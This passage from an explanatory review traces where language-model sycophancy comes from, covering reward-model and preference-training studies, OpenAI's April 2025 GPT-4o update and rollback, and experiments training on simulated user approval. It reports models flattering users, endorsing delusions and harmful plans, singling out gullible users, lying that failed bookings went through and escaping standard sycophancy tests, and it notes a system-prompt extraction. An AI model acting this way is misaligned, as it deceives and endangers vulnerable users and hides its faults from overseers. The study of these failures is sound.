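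The best-of-N result follows partly from the test's design, because the same kind of score both defines the gap and selects the answers. The result could still have been different, because the researchers measured the gap on answers from another model, some of which might have been unlike anything the tested model would write. But best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. In the worked example, every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correcting one, and choosing the best of five would raise endorsement from 20% to 67%. A gap of 20 instead of 0.20 would produce the same increase. The test therefore supports the predicted direction of the change but provides little evidence about its size in ordinary training.

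Sharma and colleagues had run similar experiments in 2023 with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It is no longer in use, but few companies have since allowed such a close look at a commercial reward model. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy declined: giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback more to what users liked.

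One would expect a mixture like this under the covariance condition, because the sign of the covariance can differ between kinds of prompt and between starting models. This variation also makes the condition hard to refute unless somebody measures the gap beforehand, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

Researchers tested the reward model with and without a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. With the exchange added, the model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned enough to tell many truthful answers from flattering ones, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect this ability.

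On the 266 misconceptions from the researchers' rater study, the Claude 2 reward model scored the polished agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so they may have lost because they were unhelpful rather than because they disagreed. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still beat them 45% of the time. When the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and selected the one the reward model scored highest, that answer was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

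### Changing only the judge

These experiments don't show how much changing only the reward alters a model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with AI judges in place of human raters. From a catalogue of 3,602 values that appear in conversations with chatbots, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote grading instructions for each value, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Some of these instructions still rewarded it explicitly. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

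For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for those trained to express the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 20 values. It grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

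This is the clearest causal evidence that a judge's preference for agreement passes into a model, and that more training passes on more of it. But the effect was small. Emphasising the values added only two points to the 37.89% reached by a model trained with a neutral judge. The whole difference of 2.95 points corresponds to a value of about 0.12 for β times the gap, compared with the 1.0 assumed in the worked example. Twenty values chosen at random gave differences in both directions, so a judge has to reward something close to agreement for the effect to appear reliably.

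Longer training or a larger model might produce more inappropriate agreement. But the neutral judge's 37.89% suggests that most of this model's inappropriate agreement came from something other than the 20 values.

### Agreement before reinforcement learning

The incentive conflict explanation is weaker if models already agree too much before anyone optimises them for approval. The first evidence that they do came from experiments by Perez and colleagues in 2022. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises those experiments as showing that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Even if RLHF sometimes increased sycophancy, as *Institutional AI* reports, it could not have been the only cause.

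In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI base models and got a different result. They showed little or no sycophancy, and only some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Pretraining evidently doesn't make all models equally sycophantic. Text from forums where like-minded people talk could teach a base model to expect agreement, and developers differ in how much of this text they use.

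Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy on opinion questions rose with size in Google's PaLM models, by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% up to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning on example tasks, raised it further, by 26.0% for the smallest model. That stage did not use human ratings of the models' answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions. A model that learns to do what users ask may then also repeat what they think.

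Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagreed partly because they were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, covering the stages from base model to release. In one test they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, and in the other they let the model answer first and then objected. In the first test they measured how far the claim shifted the model's log-odds as well as whether the answer changed, because a confident model's log-odds can shift a long way without its answer changing.

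Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model's answers, and a professor's claims had more influence than those of a stranger who was usually wrong. Naming an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of what looks like deference in a base model may simply be the effect of mentioning an option.

When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the most confidence. In the Tülu 3 family, this behaviour peaked right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage of training.

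Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) also found in *No Matter Who You Are* that supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to make models more agreeable. They trained two base models from Google's Gemma 2 family, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference pairs. The larger model's score for emotionally validating people who were in the wrong in r/AmITheAsshole posts rose from 0.04 to 0.45 after the first stage and to 0.49 after the second. The smaller model abandoned correct answers when challenged 2% of the time before training, 63% after the first stage and 56% after the second.

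Sun and colleagues mainly studied what they call addressivity, the quality of being directed at somebody, as a chat model's replies are. They found features that are active when a model addresses someone, then artificially strengthened or weakened them. This moved sycophancy significantly in the expected direction in 112 of 120 comparisons in the two chat models they tested, but in only 4 of 64 in the corresponding base models. They also replaced the usual label "user" with the name John during training, and the resulting model was about as sycophantic towards other names as towards John.

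These findings suggest that post-training teaches models to agree with whomever they are replying to. That is consistent with both a general habit of pleasing people and the obedience that Wei and colleagues describe, and Sun and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

Base models may be less steadfast in conversation than these results suggest. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the larger Gemma base model dropped correct answers under challenge 58% of the time, and Yang and colleagues recorded rates of 59% to 78% for three base models facing a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so their results depend heavily on how researchers present the conversation to them. Yao and colleagues had to exclude one base model because it stopped giving usable answers after the objection.

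### Learning to agree from neutral examples

Yang and colleagues, whose stage-by-stage comparison found that preference training added little, also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it chose the answer that matched a user's opinion with its activity when it chose the other answer, and averaged the difference to get a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

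The direction may pick up more than sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets were full of personal stories and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". In the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones in all three families, as the incentive conflict explanation requires. But the largest increase on any test after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points during a last stage of reinforcement learning. That stage is meant to reward answers a program can check, which has no obvious connection to approval.

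*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of preference training on the same model. The model gave up a correct multiple-choice answer after a blunt objection 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This is a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds, slightly more than in the worked example. In Yang and colleagues' test of pushback on OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at that stage. Their rebuttals were more elaborate, and the model was already giving way most of the time before preference training.

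The preference data in Blank and colleagues' study contained no visible flattery. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, each time with good reason. For about half of the data, OLMo's developers had labelled a large model's answers as preferred and a small model's as rejected, assuming that the large model writes better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way to an objection. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate of giving way dropped to 0.6%.

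They repeated the procedure with 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training only to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase. Filtering out the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, also reports that removing 30,000 answer pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

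These experiments support one half of the incentive conflict explanation by showing that preference training can spread a tendency far beyond the examples that carry it, a step that Shapira and colleagues' proof leaves out. They weaken the other half because nobody in this process preferred agreement. The developers preferred better writing, and sycophancy spread with it because the model that wrote better happened to be more sycophantic. If approval did reward agreement, it would have to have done so earlier, in the training of the large model.

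The same uncertainty applies to supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the example data for their three models came from frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training. They could not trace any influence this had, because the companies that make the frontier models don't publish how they train them.

Preference training can still be partly responsible for a model's agreement when that agreement began earlier. If fine-tuning takes a model from almost never endorsing a belief to endorsing it a fifth of the time, a reward gap can then have a much larger effect. A reward that favoured correction even slightly should reduce the agreement, as in the worked example, where it falls from 20% to 8%. Sharma and colleagues made this argument about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. If its reward model had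 strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

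## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

Much of the experimental work on reward and agreement uses small open models, and outsiders rarely learn what happens when a company changes the reward for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users objected within days, and the company restored an earlier version and then published a fairly detailed account of its mistake. The episode is a natural experiment, in which people can compare what came before and after a change that no researcher arranged. The comparison is messy because OpenAI also changed things other than the reward.

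### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was showering them with praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

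Other replies were more worrying. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, says that when a Reddit user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking their truth after they mentioned stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. These replies closely resemble the invented one about the secret mission. But the evidence for them comes from what users chose to post, and some users, like the one with the cereal cafe, were trying to provoke the chatbot. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case.

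In its review of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the updated model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI was therefore admitting that the model had endorsed users' views as well as being too warm.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. He found that OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded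 or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe in the old system prompt did not cause the chatbot's behavior, according to a correction Willison later added. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The prompt had briefly seemed responsible because Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the prompt had been the only cause, the episode would reveal little about training, because the chatbot would have been following an instruction to mirror its users. The cause had to be in the model itself, which OpenAI had retrained, and the new prompt was a stopgap until the old model was back.

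### A reward from the thumbs

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In its review of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that this had probably amplified the shift.

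OpenAI does not say how it combines its signals, but a simple weighted average shows how an extra one can undo the work of another. Suppose the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total reward. Then

total reward gap = (1 − w) × primary gap + w × thumbs gap.

Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the primary signal favours correcting a user's false belief, with a gap of −0.10, and the thumbs signal favours endorsing it, with a gap of +0.40. With no thumbs signal, the total gap is −0.10. If the thumbs signal has a 20% share, the two cancel out. At 30%, the total gap is +0.05, so training rewards endorsement. If the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time and β is 10, idealised RLHF lowers endorsement to about 8% with no thumbs signal, but raises it to 29% with a 30% share and 53% with a 50% share. The primary signal is still in use and still favours correction in each case,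 so a developer who checked each signal separately would find no new fault in either.

Thumbs data also differ from the paired comparisons that most reward models learn from. In a paired comparison, both answers respond to the same message from the same person, so that person's mood cannot explain why one was preferred. A thumbs-up rates a single reply and may come from someone who was already delighted with their own idea. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which button a user would press. If the chatbot tends to write more warmly to delighted users, that reward model could learn to favor warmth when the users' good mood was the reason for the thumbs-up. OpenAI's review doesn't discuss this possibility.

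Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, suspects that the people who regularly press thumbs-up are an odd group, whereas a thumbs-down usually comes from frustration. He thinks the new reward was too easy to over-optimise, so training favoured replies that scored well without being better. How strongly training optimises a reward depends on the reward's weight and on how much it varies between the model's possible answers, so Lambert goes too far when he says that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise the simplest one.

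Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who considers it important and understudied whether the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. The studies of preference data could not settle this conjecture. The thumbs buttons are an extreme case because only the user presses them. The April update is what one would expect if Schulman is right, but also if people who didn't write the prompts were just as biased in their ratings, so it cannot decide the question.

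It is not entirely clear how new the thumbs reward was. In its first statement, OpenAI said it uses thumbs data to shape its models in general, but in its review it described the thumbs reward as new in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, traced the use of other signals from users back to the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. People involved in the training told the reporters that the method was known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

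According to the same article, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on LM Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. The training had apparently made the model more popular without making it noticeably more capable. Flattery may not explain the extra popularity, since people also like clear layout and a friendly tone. Still, Chatbot Arena was the dataset in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the largest preference for agreeing with users who were morally in the wrong. Engineers kept using signals from users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

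### Good scores and a bad feeling

According to OpenAI's review, the update passed the company's four kinds of pre-release check. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users who want help to harm others, which is a different problem from a chatbot harming users by agreeing with them. There were also tests of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No deployment test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, said models should not be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

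A third check was the A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers built many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently, and narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

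Experts also try out each model by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. They found it too eager to keep conversations going and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's review gives a slightly different account, in which the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The difference may just be between what people discussed and what they formally reported. If the *New York Times* account is right, though, the company had a more precise warning than its review suggests.

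OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. Lambert is fairly sympathetic, arguing that researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches and that a company with a hundred encouraging numbers and a few uneasy testers will usually go with the numbers. But user approval was part of both the model's training and the A/B test it had to pass. A model that had become too good at winning approval would therefore do well on the test, so the test could hardly have caught the problem.

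HH's good scores are evidence against the explanation that sycophancy rose in April because the model had become less competent. A less competent model should have done worse on tests of ability, but HH was among the best candidates. This argument is limited because tests of mathematics and coding are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise the beginning of a manic episode, and HH might have been no better at this than the version it replaced. But if the model was equally poor at this before and after the update, that would not explain why its behaviour changed.

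The public reaction is harder to explain by saying that people enjoy flattery. The A/B testers liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. One possible reason is that people enjoy flattery in a single reply but tire of it when it is repeated. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Another is that the complaints came from people who follow AI closely and recognise a change in tone, while many others were content. Sharon Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, had both reactions. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), she admits that she enjoyed the praise for her outlines until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

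Not everyone would have reached Goldman's second stage. Users who doubt the praise can press thumbs-down or complain on Reddit, and so help correct the model, but users who believe it have no reason to complain. The April backlash therefore guarded against flattery that people could recognise, and it came from the people least likely to believe it.

### Coming back every day

The thumbs reward acted on the model during training, and OpenAI's choice among the finished candidates was a second source of pressure, which depended on what the company wanted from its product. Choosing among several versions by A/B test resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the company selects a whole model instead of a single answer. Even without any training reward for pleasing people, some candidates would have been more flattering than others, and a test of what users like and return to would tend to favour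 them. One choice from a handful of candidates is weak selection, but HH was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. If OpenAI chose the others in a similar way, small steps in the same direction could have added up.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it at all. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Schechner and colleagues report that staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to daily use on internal dashboards, and that a person who worked on the model called the increase from training on user feedback a "wow" bump.

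OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but approval also made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more willing to return, so a rising return rate can reflect usefulness, flattery or both.

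OpenAI had some evidence that more use is not always a good sign. In late 2024, it and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more. In either case, a company that measures success by daily returns will count some of its most vulnerable users as successes.

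Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and many users objected. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some complained it had forgotten their rapport. Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

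Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had used the same alarm in the spring for the sycophancy crisis. In December Altman went further and declared a "code red", telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena. By then the company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. These safeguards may well work, but the incentive that had favoured HH was as strong at the end of the year as in April, and probably stronger.

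Commentators disagree about how far anyone at OpenAI intended the flattery. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has said developers trained ChatGPT to flatter because users are extremely sensitive to honest assessments of their personality. Lambert says the April change was a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate choice, and that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about retention at all. He also notes that heavy use increases OpenAI's computing costs.

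Lambert was writing in early May 2025, before the reporting on return rates and dashboards. His informants could still be right about themselves, because the people who design rewards may not be the people who choose which model to release. The incentive conflict explanation doesn't require anyone to have wanted a flattering chatbot. In April, OpenAI rewarded approval both in training and in choosing HH for release.

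Courts may have to decide how much of this was by design. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it built ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. The Arizona attorney general's press release describes "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails" (quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The allegations had not been proven in court when the states sued, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes.

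### What putting the old model back could not settle

The update and its rollback don't isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reversed all the changes to the model together when it restored the earlier version. In its review, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". For example, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, where teams examined what went into HH and decided that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward could have tested this, but neither OpenAI's review nor the newspaper mentions such a test.

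It is also not known how much more sycophantic HH was than the previous version. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so its review gives no figures from before and after the update, and the public evidence consists of complaints, screenshots and OpenAI's own account. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Sycophancy probably did increase, since a company has little reason to invent such a fault in its own product, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the size of the increase with what theory or smaller experiments would predict.

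A more serious problem is that the restored version was apparently too sycophantic as well. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but it was a late-March update, known to staff as GG, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among these and report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, the withdrawn update, it cannot explain why GG flattered people. At most, it explains why HH was so much more agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it.

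GG's sycophancy may have come from the earlier training on users' choices between paired replies. The incentive conflict explanation would then still hold, but the conflict would have started earlier. The sycophancy may instead have come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, as in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, or from both. OpenAI has not published enough about GG's training for outsiders to tell.

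The reported cases of harm don't match the dates of the update either. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only about four days, too short to explain delusions that built up over weeks of conversation.

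Some of the private lawsuits concern events after the rollback. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* dates the disputed advice to combine two drugs to 31 May 2025. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a suit over a woman who died in February 2026, after GPT-4o allegedly advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI responded that both cases involved older versions of ChatGPT and that its safeguards have since improved. A third suit, described in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, covers conversations from January 2024 to July 2025, which began before GPT-4o was released.

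If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT was endorsing dangerous plans both before OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward and after it withdrew HH, so the update's four days in April cannot have been the source of the problem. A trained habit of pleasing could still explain the endorsements, since every version of GPT-4o had been trained partly on what users liked.

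## From flattery to endorsing delusions, risky plans and self-harm

Most experiments on trained agreeableness measure small faults, such as praising a weak poem or dropping a correct answer to a quiz question. Encouraging somebody to go back to drugs is far worse, and the training that produces the small faults does not necessarily produce it, because developers also train chatbots to protect people. In grave cases, the reward for pleasing users competes with a reward for keeping them safe.

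How strongly safety training competes with trained agreeableness should depend on the harm. The conflict is clearest with suicide, because developers train chatbots to discourage it and to point the user to a crisis line. Risky plans are harder to write a rule for, since leaving a job or a marriage is sometimes wise. A delusion may contain nothing that a safety rule covers, as when a user believes they have discovered a new branch of mathematics. If a reward for pleasing users causes all three kinds of endorsement, chatbots should endorse delusions most readily and self-harm least. But if the cause is a lack of competence, the order should be much the same, because a plain statement of suicidal intent is also easier to recognise than a delusion.

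### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on the approval of simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially high or low ratings, used as positive and negative examples, then repeated the process with the new version. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single rated replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

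In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting somebody, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. In another, undecided users asked whether they should try something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Other users asked political questions, or tried to book a trip through a chatbot whose booking tool failed without them seeing it.

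Within a few rounds the model was encouraging the therapy users, and it eventually advised them on how to do what they wanted to do. It left out the drawbacks when talking to the undecided users, and many more of them went ahead. It agreed with political views, however extreme, and told people that failed bookings had gone through. Training on user feedback also made Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

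A model rewarded for supporting harm will tend to support it, so the experiment's design nearly guarantees this part of the result. But the earlier safety training did surprisingly little to prevent it. KTO can reinforce only replies that the model produces, and hardly any were harmful at the start. The researchers suspect that KTO is good at picking up small changes in harmless replies that raise the rating, which would let the model move towards harm gradually.

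In a more realistic version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful support, while the other 98% rated sound advice more highly. Each user had a short background, which for the 2% implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful wishes and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. When two users differed only in these traits, the model encouraged the one who had them and cautioned the other. The same pattern appeared when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, so some cue that separates the two groups seems to be enough.

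The majority's good ratings don't protect the minority if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose that supporting a harmful plan earns 1 point more than caution from the 2%, and 1 point less from everyone else. If the model could not tell users apart, the average reward gap would be 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96, and training would teach it to caution everybody. If the messages reveal which kind of user is writing, the gap is +1 on prompts from the 2% and −1 on the rest, so training teaches the model to support the harmful plan for the 2% and caution everyone else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's proof also treats prompts separately.

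Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are less exposed to this, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Users who press ChatGPT's thumbs buttons lack this protection, because their messages reveal something about them. A user who believes in a secret mission and likes hearing about it would be easy to recognise and generous with approval. It is uncertain whether real users' messages give such clear cues. The researchers did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing such a model to the public would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

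They also ran Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests on the trained models. The scores often did not change even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, and there was no difference when only 2% had. A company could therefore have a chatbot that supports relapse in dependent users and see nothing unusual on a standard test of flattery. This is some evidence against the idea that grave endorsement is ordinary flattery taken further, because these models learned to endorse harm with little increase in ordinary flattery. The behavior they learned also carried over to other topics in the same setting, and often to other settings.

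Adding safety examples during training barely helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips. General examples of good behaviour did little against a reward for one specific kind of bad behaviour, so the protective reward has to cover the particular harm.

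When the researchers had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence of why the model gave the advice, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. But a developer who searches a model's reasoning for explicit statements about pleasing the user may not find any.

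### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Nobody in the experiment rewarded approval or asked for help with anything harmful.

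The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase across models was below nine points on every test.

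The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. In their example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

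About seven of those 11 points appeared even when the user had stated no belief, so only about four seem to come from agreeing with the user. The other seven need another explanation, since a model cannot please somebody by getting a neutral trivia question wrong. A general loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model's drop on one test. Shorter answers don't explain it either, because adjusting for length left a gap of 7 points.

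The researchers also trained cold versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. They counted validating language as part of warmth, so their training examples may have taught some agreement directly.

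Raters in *Social Sycophancy* rewarded warmth but not acceptance of the user's framing, so they did not seem to be rewarding endorsement. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that raters' approval of warmth could still produce endorsement indirectly, if training a model to be warm also makes it agree more. The experiment used fine-tuning instead of a reward, so someone still has to show that preference training for warmth has the same effect.

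The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did. This fits the expectation that models agree less where developers have trained hardest against it, although the test used blunt requests for harmful help, not messages from people in despair.

### Nineteen people's conversations

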